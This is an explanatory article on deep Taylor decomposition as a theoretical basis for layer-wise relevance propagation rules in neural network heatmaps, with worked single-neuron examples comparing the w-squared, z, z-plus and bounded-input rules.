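# Deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical basis for relevance propagation rules

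## Why did relevance propagation rules need a justification?

Deep Taylor decomposition is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the network's inputs. Montavon, Bach and three colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* as a mathematical basis for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of techniques already in use. All five had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP a few months earlier. LRP gave convincing pictures, but the group had chosen the settings in its formulas largely by trial. In the newer paper, they set out to derive such formulas from calculus.

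The networks in question consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Most of the theory concerns one kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It takes the values x_i from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, adds the products and a bias b_j, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

Training sets the network's weights and biases. Each step in the network's computation is simple, but an image classifier combines so many that nobody can tell from the weights why it labelled a photograph "cat".

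LRP assigns each pixel, and each neuron inside the network, a number called its relevance, which is its share of the network's output. A heatmap is the full set of pixel relevances, usually drawn as colours over the image. The same idea applies to text or brain recordings, though most of the literature is written in terms of pixels.

Relevance differs from sensitivity, an older measure that scores each pixel by the squared derivative of the output. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ_i x_i w_i. Sensitivity gives pixel i the score w_i², regardless of the pixel's value. A decomposition of the output gives it x_i w_i, which is nonzero only if the pixel's value is nonzero and the classifier responds to that pixel. In their photograph of a scooter, LRP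 mostly marks the scooter, while sensitivity analysis marks stretches of empty street because a scooter-like shape placed there would raise the classifier's output.

### The two rules and their settings

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by a set of constraints and left the exact formula open. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the output f(x). Every neuron j then passes its relevance R_j down to the neurons that feed it, and every lower neuron i adds up what it receives. If R_ij is the amount that passes from j to i, the constraints are

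Σ_i R_ij = R_j and R_i = Σ_j R_ij

so the total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into a node must flow out of it.

The size of each R_ij still has to be chosen. An obvious option is to share relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum. If z_ij = x_i w_ij is that contribution and z_j is the whole sum, including the bias, the proportional rule is R_ij = (z_ij / z_j) R_j. This rule conserves relevance except for the part assigned to the bias, but it can produce very large values when z_j is close to zero. For example, if three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −2.99 to a neuron without a bias, the sum is 0.01, and the inputs receive 200, 100 and −299 times the neuron's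 relevance.

Bach and colleagues proposed two repairs. The epsilon rule pushes the denominator away from zero by a constant ε:

R_ij = z_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j if z_j ≥ 0, and z_ij / (z_j − ε) · R_j if z_j < 0

This bounds the shares, at the price of losing some relevance at every layer; a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

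R_ij = (α · pos(z_ij) / pos_j + β · neg(z_ij) / neg_j) · R_j, with α + β = 1

Here pos( ) and neg( ) take the positive and negative parts of a number, and pos_j and neg_j are the sums of those parts over all inputs and the bias. Later papers flip the sign of β and write the condition as α − β = 1, so the original paper's setting α = 2, β = −1 becomes α = 2, β = 1.

An example with one neuron shows how much the settings matter. The neuron's inputs contribute 2, 1 and −2, it has no bias, and it has a relevance of 1 to distribute among those inputs.

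| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The third input has negative relevance in the first two rows, equal in size to the first input's positive relevance, and zero relevance in the last row. Three of the four rows conserve relevance exactly, so conservation is not enough to choose between them.

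Bach and colleagues tried ε = 0.01, ε = 100, and α = 2 with β = −1 on a large pre-trained image classifier. The small ε gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, and the large ε gave smoother, more positive maps. Their explanation was that the stabiliser ε damps neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, and that these neurons probably produce most of the negative shares, but they described this as a qualitative argument checked on a small number of images. With α = 2 and β = −1, the negative shares total half as much as the positive ones, which accounts for the mostly positive heatmaps. Samek and colleagues later recommended the same setting because it gave "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

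Settings that worked well on one network could work poorly on another. In the supplement to the deep Taylor paper, Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, but tended to give overly sparse heatmaps on the deeper GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance on a network for handwritten digits. They also say that users typically choose α and ε to get heatmaps of the desired quality.

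People compute heatmaps partly to find out whether a network relies on the object in the picture or on something accidental in the background. If someone has adjusted the propagation rule until the heatmap highlights the object, that highlighting is weaker evidence about the network than it looks. Bach and colleagues listed as an open question whether there was an analytical justification for making relevance proportional to weighted activations. They added that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap except by looking at it or by using their own test, in which they altered high-scoring pixels and watched the output fall.

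### Why conservation is not enough

A justification needs some standard of correctness. The one adopted for deep Taylor decomposition appears in the 2015 paper and again in its 2017 journal version, by Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*. It assumes a function f that is never negative, where f(x) = 0 means that the object is absent from the image x and larger values mean stronger evidence for it. The definitions are these:

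- A heatmap is conservative if its scores always sum to the output: Σ_i R_i(x) = f(x) for every x.
- It is positive if no score is ever below zero: R_i(x) ≥ 0 for every x and every i.
- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

Consistency requires every pixel to score zero when the network detects nothing, because positivity rules out positive and negative scores that cancel.

The positivity condition amounts to assuming that no pixel counts against the network's classification. Bach and colleagues, in the original LRP paper, wanted negative scores to mark evidence against a class, as when the open top of a handwritten 4 counts against reading it as a 9. They constructed a conserving rule under which every input takes the sign of the output, but dismissed it as unrealistic for many classification problems. The positivity condition therefore excluded information that LRP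 had been designed to show. It also ruled out the α = 2 setting, which had produced the sharpest heatmaps.

Even so, the standard is far too weak to pick out a good heatmap, as Montavon and colleagues show with two examples. One spreads the output evenly over all d pixels:

R_i(x) = f(x) / d for every i

The other puts everything on the first pixel:

R_1(x) = f(x), and R_i(x) = 0 for every other i

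A uniform grey rectangle and a single dot in the corner are both consistent heatmaps for every network and every image, because each sums to the output and is never negative. Bach and colleagues had suggested an extra condition, under which an input with a larger positive contribution to a neuron may not receive a smaller share of its relevance. This rules out the dot in most cases, but still allows an even split among a neuron's inputs.

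Montavon and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every condition needed to rule out all but the sensible heatmaps. They proposed that the scores should instead get their meaning from the mathematical model that generates them, and they chose the Taylor expansion as that model. They kept consistency as a check on the result.

### Expanding the whole network

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its slope there. For a network f, an input x and a chosen point x̃,

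f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + remainder

The sum has one term per pixel, which is just what a heatmap needs. The constant f(x̃) is in the way, but it vanishes if x̃ is a root point, that is, a point where f(x̃) = 0. What is left defines the relevance of each pixel:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects buildings. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and their product is large where both are large. The root point is the baseline for the explanation, so the scores account for why the output is f(x) rather than zero, its value at x̃.

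A similar technique was already in use in labour economics. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca published a method for splitting the wage gap between men and women into contributions from measurable differences between the two groups. It assumes a linear model. Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that Oaxaca's formula is a first-order Taylor expansion and used this to extend it to nonlinear models. Replacing the two groups with an image and its root point gives the heatmap formula. Bazen and Joutard also noted that a nonlinear model always leaves a remainder unless one chooses the basis of the decomposition in an ad hoc or circular way.

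A small example shows where the remainder comes from in a ReLU network. Suppose a network with one input sums two neurons, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2). At x = 3 its output is 2 + 1 = 3. The nearest root is at x = 1, and just above it only the first neuron is active, so the slope is 1. The expansion therefore assigns the input a relevance of 1 · (3 − 1) = 2. This leaves out a third of the output, because the second neuron only becomes active above x = 2 and so doesn't contribute to the slope at the root.

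A ReLU network is piecewise linear. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which the network's gradient is constant, and crossing into another region means that some neuron has switched on or off. If the root point and the input lie in the same linear region, the remainder of the Taylor expansion is zero.

There is one class of networks for which such a root always exists. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. One can therefore shrink the input almost to nothing and bring the output almost to zero without leaving the linear region. Montavon and colleagues use this limiting point as the root, and the formula reduces to

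R_i = (∂f/∂x_i) · x_i

with the derivative now taken at the input itself. This is the attribution known as gradient times input, and on bias-free networks the plain proportional rule yields the same scores. It conserves relevance exactly, though it does not guarantee positive scores.

Gradient times input can also be erratic. Montavon and colleagues examine a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive inputs. For the inputs (1.01, 1), the method gives all the relevance to the first, and for (1, 1.01) it gives all the relevance to the second, even though the inputs barely change and the output stays the same.

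Such jumps occur throughout deep networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review of explanation methods, describes an effect known as shattered gradients, in which the gradient of a deep network locally resembles white noise and the number of its discontinuities grows, in the worst case, exponentially with depth. Any heatmap built on that gradient is noisy too. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) concludes that the expansion is therefore valid only within a small neighbourhood of the input, and that a usable root point would have to lie inside it.

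Finding the root is a further obstacle. The natural candidate is the nearest one, the solution of

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0, with ξ a permissible input

For a smooth function on unrestricted inputs, the nearest root guarantees positive scores, because the gradient there points along x − x̃. But finding it takes many evaluations of the network and may fail, since the problem is in general not convex. Montavon and colleagues found that the search required too much computation to run on CaffeNet and GoogleNet. On their much smaller digit networks, they settled for the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value, and the resulting heatmaps still lost a large fraction of the relevance.

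Finding a root can be just as unhelpful as failing to find one. Montavon and colleagues point out that in large networks the nearest root often looks the same as the input, citing work on images, now called adversarial examples, that a network misclassifies after a change too faint to see. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a tiny adjustment to each can add up to a large change in the output. The nearest root may therefore still show the building. The difference x − x̃ is then only faint noise, and multiplying it by a gradient does not explain the prediction. Bach and colleagues considered searching farther away, along the straight line from the input to the closest example of a different class, but natural images are so sparse among all possible pixel grids that the line would probably pass through images unlike any real photograph.

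The demands on a root point therefore conflict, because it should be close to the input for the expansion to be accurate but far enough away for the object to be gone. Adding the higher-order terms of the expansion does not help much, since most of them involve several pixels at once and there is no evident way to divide such a term among the pixels.

Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single expansion with many small ones, one for each neuron, each with its own root point. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron has its root at 1 and contributes 1 · (3 − 1) = 2, and the second has its root at 2 and contributes 1 · (3 − 2) = 1. Together they account for the full output of 3. A single ReLU neuron has only one kink, so its roots can be found with simple algebra instead of a search. Montavon and colleagues compare this approach to backpropagation, the standard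 training algorithm, which can be understood either as computing a gradient or as passing messages backward through the network. They hoped relevance propagation would have the same kind of dual interpretation, and they reported that the small expansions yield rules similar to the alpha-beta and epsilon rules, with definite values for the parameters that users had been setting by hand.

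## How does a Taylor expansion of one neuron become a propagation rule?

Montavon and colleagues begin with a network that has a single layer of ReLU neurons, which they call detection neurons. The network's output x_k is the sum of their outputs:

x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j), with b_j ≤ 0

x_k = Σ_j x_j

In a digit detector, for example, each detection neuron might respond to a pen stroke in a particular place, and the output would be the sum of those responses.

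In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) assume that a first-order Taylor expansion is the correct way to explain a single neuron. They then add restrictions on the inputs, and further layers, while departing from that expansion as little as possible. The rules they derive depend on this assumption, which they don't prove.

### From the output to the detection neurons

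The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its value, so R_k = Σ_j x_j. The derivative of this sum with respect to each x_j is 1 everywhere, and an expansion at a root point x̃ therefore gives detection neuron j the relevance

R_j = x_j − x̃_j

The root has to satisfy Σ_j x̃_j = 0, and many points do. Suppose there are two detection neurons, with outputs 3 and 1. The point (1, −1) is a root and splits the relevance into 2 and 2. The point (−2, 2) is also a root and splits it into 5 and −1. But neither point could ever occur in the network, because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. The only non-negative numbers that sum to zero are all zero, so the one permissible root is x̃ = 0, and

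R_j = x_j

The two neurons receive 3 and 1, as most people would guess. The expansion alone allows infinitely many other splits, and only the limits on what the layer can output rule them out. At the next layer down, those limits allow more than one split.

### From a detection neuron to its inputs

Since R_j = x_j, the relevance of a detection neuron is itself a ReLU function of the network's inputs:

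R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

Here, R_j can be written exactly as a function of the layer below. In a deeper network, R_j also depends on the layers above, so writing it this way requires a further approximation.

The quantity inside the maximum is the neuron's pre-activation. If it is zero or negative, R_j = 0 and the neuron has no relevance to pass down. The expansion gives the same result, because the input x is then itself a root point, so every difference x_i − x̃_i is zero.

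If the pre-activation is positive, the neuron is active and one has to find a root at a different input. The points where the pre-activation equals zero form a flat boundary in input space, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The neuron is active on one side of this boundary and outputs zero on the other. The boundary is the neuron's hinge, and every point on it is a root.

Montavon and colleagues pick one of these points by choosing a search direction v^(j) and moving from x along it until they reach the hinge. The root then has the form

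x̃^(j) = x + t v^(j)

for some number t. To find t, set the pre-activation at this point to zero (leaving out the superscript on v for readability):

Σ_i (x_i + t v_i) w_ij + b_j = 0

The terms without t add up to the pre-activation at x, which equals R_j because the neuron is active. This leaves R_j + t Σ_i v_i w_ij = 0, so

t = −R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

The distance from the root to the input, along each coordinate, is therefore

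x_i − x̃_i = −t v_i = v_i R_j / Σ_i' v_i' w_i'j

The derivative of an active neuron with respect to input i is its weight w_ij. Multiplying the derivative by the distance gives the relevance that passes from neuron j to input i:

R_ij = [v_i w_ij / Σ_i' v_i' w_i'j] · R_j

Each input adds up what it receives from all the detection neurons, and the result is the general propagation rule:

R_i = Σ_j [v_i^(j) w_ij / Σ_i' v_i'^(j) w_i'j] · R_j

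Inactive neurons need no separate formula, since R_j = 0 removes them from the sum.

The fractions for each neuron add up to 1 whatever v is, so every search direction conserves relevance. Doubling v or reversing its sign changes nothing because the factor cancels, so only the line of the search matters. The bias also cancels, because it is the same at the root as at the input. It affects how much relevance the neuron has to distribute but receives none of it, unlike in the proportional LRP rule.

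Whether the shares are non-negative depends on v. They are all non-negative if each v_i is zero or has the same sign as the weight w_ij. Moving toward the root then never lowers an input that has a negative weight.

The formula fails only when Σ_i v_i w_ij = 0. The search direction is then perpendicular to the weight vector, so it runs parallel to the hinge and never meets it. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* notes that every other direction leads to a root if the inputs are unrestricted.

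### An example neuron

Suppose a neuron has inputs x = (2, 1, 1), weights w = (1, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.5. Its pre-activation is 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it is active, with an output of 1 and a relevance of 1 to distribute.

With v = (1, 0, 0), the denominator is Σ_i v_i w_i = 1, so t = −1 and the root is (1, 1, 1). The pre-activation there is 1 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The root differs from the input only in the first coordinate, so the first input receives all the relevance.

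Other directions lead to other points on the same hinge:

| Search direction v | Root point | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Every row has the same neuron, input and output, and conserves relevance. In the second row, the second input receives all the relevance even though its weight is negative, because relevance here measures the effect of moving from the root to the actual input. The second input falls from 2 at the root, where the neuron outputs zero, to 1 at the actual input, and this decrease makes the neuron active.

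The root in the third row has a negative coordinate, which is allowed if the inputs can be any real numbers but impossible if they come from other ReLU neurons. The root in the last row is allowed in both cases, but it gives the second input a negative share because v_2 is positive and that input's weight is negative.

A search direction almost parallel to the hinge gives extreme results. With v = (1, 1, 0.1), the denominator is only 0.05, the shares are 20, −20 and 1, and the root is (−18, −19, −1), far from the input. This geometry explains why the proportional LRP rule also gives extreme shares when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel.

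### Why there is no remainder

The remainder in a whole-network expansion comes from neurons switching on or off, and a single neuron has only one place where it can switch. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a ReLU neuron as two linear pieces, one active and one inactive. If the root and the input both lie on the active piece, the first-order expansion is exact.

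The difficulty is that the root lies on the edge of that piece, where the neuron has two different slopes. Approaching the hinge from the active side, the derivative with respect to input i is w_ij. From the inactive side, it is zero. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the active side, as *A Rigorous Study* spells out, and the example neuron shows why. Searching along v = (1, 0, 0), suppose one stops slightly early, at (1.01, 1, 1). The neuron's output there is 0.01 and its slope in the first input is 1, so the expansion gives

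0.01 + 1 · (2 − 1.01) = 1

which is exactly right, with 0.99 going to the first input and 0.01 left undistributed. As the stopping point approaches the hinge, the undistributed part shrinks to zero. If one instead goes slightly too far, to (0.9, 1, 1), both the output and the slope are zero. The expansion then assigns no relevance to anything, and the neuron's whole output ends up in the remainder.

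The one-sided derivative is a limit of ordinary expansions taken just inside the active region. The 2016 paper by Montavon and colleagues describes the root as a point in the active region where the output is close to zero. Expanding at any other point in the active region would be just as exact but would leave part of the output undistributed, which is why the limit is taken at the hinge.

The convention matters more here than in most uses of ReLU networks because these root points lie exactly on a hinge by construction, which ordinary inputs rarely do. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the two pieces of a ReLU agree in value at the hinge and differ only in derivative, and that automatic differentiation software commits to one piece. A program that evaluated the gradient at the root using the inactive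 piece would return an empty heatmap. In practice, implementations don't need to evaluate anything at the root, because the general formula already contains the correct slope. Montavon and colleagues implement their rules with a few matrix multiplications per layer.

### Why each neuron has its own root

Montavon and colleagues at first wrote the expansion with one root point for the whole layer in their general description of the method. They introduced separate roots, marked by the superscript (j), when they discussed the one-layer network. The 2017 journal version has separate roots from the start.

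A second detection neuron shows the problem with using the same root for every neuron. Suppose it has weights (0, 1, 1) and bias −1, and receives the same input, (2, 1, 1). Its output is also 1, so the network's output is 2. The first neuron's root, (1, 1, 1), is not a root for the second, whose output there is still 1. Searching along (0, 1, 0) instead finds a root for the second neuron at (2, 0, 1) and assigns its relevance to the second input. Summed over both neurons, the inputs' relevances are 1, 1 and 0, which add up to the network's output.

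These two hinges share some points, such as (1.5, 1, 0), but using that point would require the same search direction for both neurons. When there are more active neurons than inputs, generally no point lies on all the hinges.

The condition b_j ≤ 0 ensures that every detection neuron outputs zero at the origin, which makes the origin a root they all share. Montavon and colleagues give this as their reason for the condition. *A Rigorous Study* objects that if the biases are negative, the gradient at the origin is also zero, so an expansion there explains nothing. The objection is correct for the network as a whole, but the neuron-by-neuron derivation still holds. It requires each neuron to reach zero somewhere between the input and the origin, and a non-positive bias guarantees this.

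Without the condition, a neuron might have no permissible root. For example, a neuron with positive weights and a bias of 1 outputs at least 1 on any non-negative input. Large trained networks do contain positive biases, and Montavon and colleagues treat each one as an extra neuron that can absorb relevance.

Using a separate root for each neuron makes a heatmap harder to interpret. Expanding the whole network at once compares the input with a single alternative image, whereas expanding each neuron separately can compare it with several. In the two-neuron example, half of the relevance comes from a comparison with (1, 1, 1) and half from a comparison with (2, 0, 1). The one-layer digit detector that Montavon and colleagues trained has 400 detection neurons, so a single heatmap could combine comparisons with up to 400 different points.

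### What remains to be chosen

Every rule that Montavon and colleagues derive for this network follows the same three steps:

1. For each active neuron, choose a line or segment that starts at the input and runs in some direction v^(j).
2. Check that it stays within the permitted inputs and contains a root.
3. Insert v^(j) into the general formula.

The second step is easy to satisfy if the segment ends at a permitted point where the neuron outputs zero, because the segment must then meet the hinge. The third step is a routine calculation. Since the weights and the relevance R_j are given, the choice of v^(j) determines the rule. The named rules, such as the w-squared and z-plus rules, differ only in this choice.

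If a neuron has no zero weights, one can choose v to produce any set of shares s_i that add up to 1. Setting v_i = s_i / w_ij makes the products v_i w_ij equal to those shares, and the formula returns them unchanged. For an even split, one can use v_i = 1 / w_ij. For the example neuron, this is v = (1, −1, 2), which leads to a root at (5/3, 4/3, 1/3) and gives each input a third of the relevance. That root has no negative coordinates, so it would be permissible even if the inputs had to be non-negative.

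## How do different input domains give the z-plus and bounded-input rules?

Montavon and colleagues choose the search direction according to the input domain, the set of values that a layer's inputs can take. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and ReLU outputs are never negative, so the neuron could never receive many of the points on the hinge as inputs.

### Any real inputs: the w-squared rule

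If the inputs can be any real numbers, every root is permissible, and Montavon and colleagues take the nearest one. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and a neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to its hinge. The search direction is therefore the weight vector itself:

v_i = w_ij

The line is endless in both directions, so it meets the hinge whatever the bias is, provided that at least one weight is nonzero. Inserting this direction into the general formula gives

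R_i = Σ_j [w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j²] · R_j

The input values do not appear in the w-squared rule's fraction, so a neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image, and only the amount R_j changes. In their 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity multiplied by saliency. The sensitivity is the squared weight, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to an input, and the saliency is the neuron's output, which measures how strongly its pattern is present. Older methods for ranking a network's input variables used absolute weights in a similar way. The factor R_j makes the w-squared rule an explanation of one particular prediction.

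### The segment to the origin: the z-rule

The z-rule comes from searching along the segment between the input and the origin, so that

v_i = x_i

This segment lies within all the domains considered here. At the origin every product x_i w_ij is zero and the pre-activation equals the bias. Since b_j ≤ 0, the neuron outputs zero there, and the segment must contain a root. The formula becomes

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j] · R_j

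The z-rule is the proportional rule from the original LRP paper (LRP-0 in later papers) without the bias in the denominator. For the example neuron from the previous section, with inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, −1, 0.5), bias −0.5 and relevance 1, LRP-0 assigns relevances of 2, −1 and 0.5 to the inputs and −0.5 to the bias. The z-rule assigns 1.333, −0.667 and 0.333 to the inputs and nothing to the bias.

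The two rules differ because of the root. For an active neuron in the one-layer network, the root is the input multiplied by the factor −b_j / (R_j − b_j), which is one third in the example. If the bias is zero, the factor is zero, so the root is the origin and the two rules coincide.

### Non-negative inputs: the z-plus rule

Inputs that come from other ReLU neurons cannot be negative, but the perpendicular line used for the w-squared rule can reach points with negative coordinates. Suppose the example neuron receives (2, 0.5, 0) instead of (2, 1, 1). Its pre-activation is still 1, but the nearest point on the hinge is now (1.556, 0.944, −0.222), and no ReLU neuron can output −0.222.

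Montavon and colleagues instead lower the inputs that excite the neuron and leave the others where they are. The segment runs from x to the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and every input with a negative weight keeps its value. Both ends have only non-negative coordinates, so every point between them does too. At the far end, the pre-activation is

Σ_i x_i neg(w_ij) + b_j ≤ 0

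where neg(w_ij) equals the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Nothing in this sum is positive, so the neuron outputs zero and the segment contains a root. The search direction is

v_i = x_i if w_ij > 0, and v_i = 0 otherwise

and the resulting formula is

R_i = Σ_j [x_i pos(w_ij) / Σ_i' x_i' pos(w_i'j)] · R_j

On non-negative inputs, the z-plus rule is the same as LRP's alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The alpha-beta rule also includes the positive part of the bias in its denominator, but this is zero when the bias is non-positive. The derivation thus gives a reason for one setting of a formula already in use. Montavon and colleagues note in their 2017 tutorial that excitation backprop, another explanation method, uses the same formula. The later gamma rule uses directions between those of the z-rule and the z-plus rule.

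### Inputs with limits: the bounded-input rule

Each pixel has a lowest permitted value l_i and a highest permitted value h_i. Montavon and colleagues assume that l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i. Whether this holds depends on how the image is encoded. In their experiments on handwritten digits, black is −0.5 and white is 1.5.

The segment now runs from x to a corner of the permitted range, where every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. The pre-activation at this corner is

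Σ_i [l_i pos(w_ij) + h_i neg(w_ij)] + b_j ≤ 0

Each product pairs a number that is at most zero with one that is at least zero, so the neuron outputs zero and the segment contains a root. The search direction is

v_i = x_i − l_i if w_ij > 0, and v_i = x_i − h_i if w_ij < 0

which gives

R_i = Σ_j [q_ij / Σ_i' q_i'j] · R_j, with q_ij = x_i w_ij − l_i pos(w_ij) − h_i neg(w_ij)

The extra terms in the bounded-input rule keep the scores from being negative. They appear in both the numerator and the denominator, whereas the stabiliser in LRP's epsilon rule appears only in the denominator.

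The limits allow dark pixels to receive relevance. A black pixel in the digit images has the value l_i, so it receives no relevance from a neuron that has a positive weight on it. If the weight is negative, the numerator is 2|w_ij|, the largest that any pixel value can produce with that weight. The heatmap can therefore mark the gap between two strokes if a digit detector responds to it. The z-plus rule would leave the gap blank if black were coded as zero, because it gives no relevance to an input whose value is zero.

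### The four rules on one neuron

The table applies all four rules to the example neuron. For the bounded-input rule, every input has a lower limit of −1 and an upper limit of 3. The products v_i w_i are then 3, 2 and 1, so the inputs receive a half, a third and a sixth of the relevance.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Distance to root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
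| w-squared | (1, −1, 0.5) | (1.556, 1.444, 0.778) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| z | (2, 1, 1) | (0.667, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.333 | −0.667 | 0.333 | 1.633 |
| z-plus | (2, 0, 1) | (1.2, 1, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.894 |
| Bounded-input | (3, −2, 2) | (1.5, 1.333, 0.667) | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.687 |

All four rules give the first input a higher score than the third. The second input, which has a weight of −1 and inhibits the neuron, gets a positive score under two rules, a negative score under one and zero under the other.

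The second input has a weight of −1 and a value of 1, so its score is the root's second coordinate minus 1. That coordinate is 1.444 for the w-squared root and 1.333 for the bounded-input root. The input is lower than both, so it receives 0.444 and 0.333 respectively. The z-rule's root has a second coordinate of only 0.333. The input is higher than this, which reduces the neuron's output, so it receives −0.667.

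The z-plus root leaves the second input at 1, so the input's difference from the root is zero and it receives no relevance. The input still affects the neuron, because raising it from 1 to 2 would reduce the pre-activation to zero and switch the neuron off. Under the z-plus rule, an inhibiting input affects how much relevance the neuron distributes but never receives any of it.

The sign of a score therefore depends on the comparison used to compute it. The second input subtracts 1 from the pre-activation, so someone who wants to know whether it counts for or against the neuron's activity would probably expect a negative score, which only the z-rule gives.

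The bounded-input score also depends on the upper limit. With a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit h of at least 2, the share of the second, inhibiting input is (h − 1) / (h + 1.5), which is 0.444 for h = 3, 0.783 for h = 10 and 0.975 for h = 100. As h grows, this share approaches 1 and the permitted range approaches the set of all non-negative inputs. The z-plus rule is meant for exactly that set, yet it gives the same input zero. The rules differ because the z-plus search holds inhibiting inputs fixed, while the bounded-input search moves them toward their upper limit. The domain cannot explain the difference, since both searches stay among non-negative values. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* makes the more general objection that an input domain does not determine a unique root.

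Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, interpret the rules as assumptions about the data. They model an input as a signal, which varies with what the neuron detects, plus noise and distractors, which vary for other reasons. Using the z-rule means assuming that the whole input is signal, while using the w-squared rule means assuming that the signal lies along the weight vector and everything else is noise or distractors.

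The assumption behind the w-squared rule is doubtful, because training also adjusts the weights to cancel distractors. For example, if the first two inputs contain the same background noise, a neuron can remove it by subtracting the second from the first. The second input's negative weight would then be unrelated to whether the neuron's feature is present, yet the w-squared rule would give that input as much relevance as the first. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the search direction should depend on how the data vary, not on the input domain.

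### Which of the rules are consistent?

A consistent heatmap has scores that add up to the output and are never negative. Since each neuron's shares add up to 1, and the relevances R_j in the one-layer network are non-negative and add up to the output, it is enough to check two things for each neuron:

- The numerators v_i w_ij are never negative.
- The denominator, which is their sum, is zero only if R_j = 0, so that no relevance gets stuck.

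In the w-squared rule, the numerators are squared weights, so their sum is zero only if all the weights are zero. In that case, the pre-activation equals the bias, which is at most zero, so R_j = 0.

For the z-plus rule, each numerator x_i pos(w_ij) is a product of two non-negative numbers. If all the numerators are zero, no input contributes positively to the neuron, so the pre-activation is at most b_j, and again R_j = 0.

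For the bounded-input rule, the numerator can be rewritten as

q_ij = (x_i − l_i) pos(w_ij) + (x_i − h_i) neg(w_ij)

The first product has two non-negative factors and the second has two non-positive ones, so q_ij ≥ 0. If every q_ij is zero, each input with a positive weight is at its lower limit, which is at most zero, and each input with a negative weight is at its upper limit, which is at least zero. No input then contributes positively, so R_j = 0 as before.

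The z-rule passes the second check but fails the first. When a neuron is active, the rule's denominator, R_j − b_j, is positive. But the numerator x_i w_ij is negative whenever a positive input has a negative weight, which is common in trained networks. Moving toward the origin lowers that input, which raises the pre-activation, and the relevance of the exciting inputs has to offset this increase. This is why the first input in the example receives 1.333, more than the neuron's entire relevance. Montavon and colleagues derive the z-rule in their supplement but claim consistency only for the other three. Gibaru and Nyiri, who derive propagation rules from an optimisation problem instead of a Taylor expansion, similarly find that among LRP-0, z-plus and the standard alpha-beta rules, only z-plus always gives scores with the same sign as the output.

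In these arguments, the condition b_j ≤ 0 ensures that a neuron whose denominator is zero has no relevance to distribute and that there is a root at the far end of each segment. The w-squared rule needs the condition only for the first purpose, and only for a neuron whose weights are all zero.

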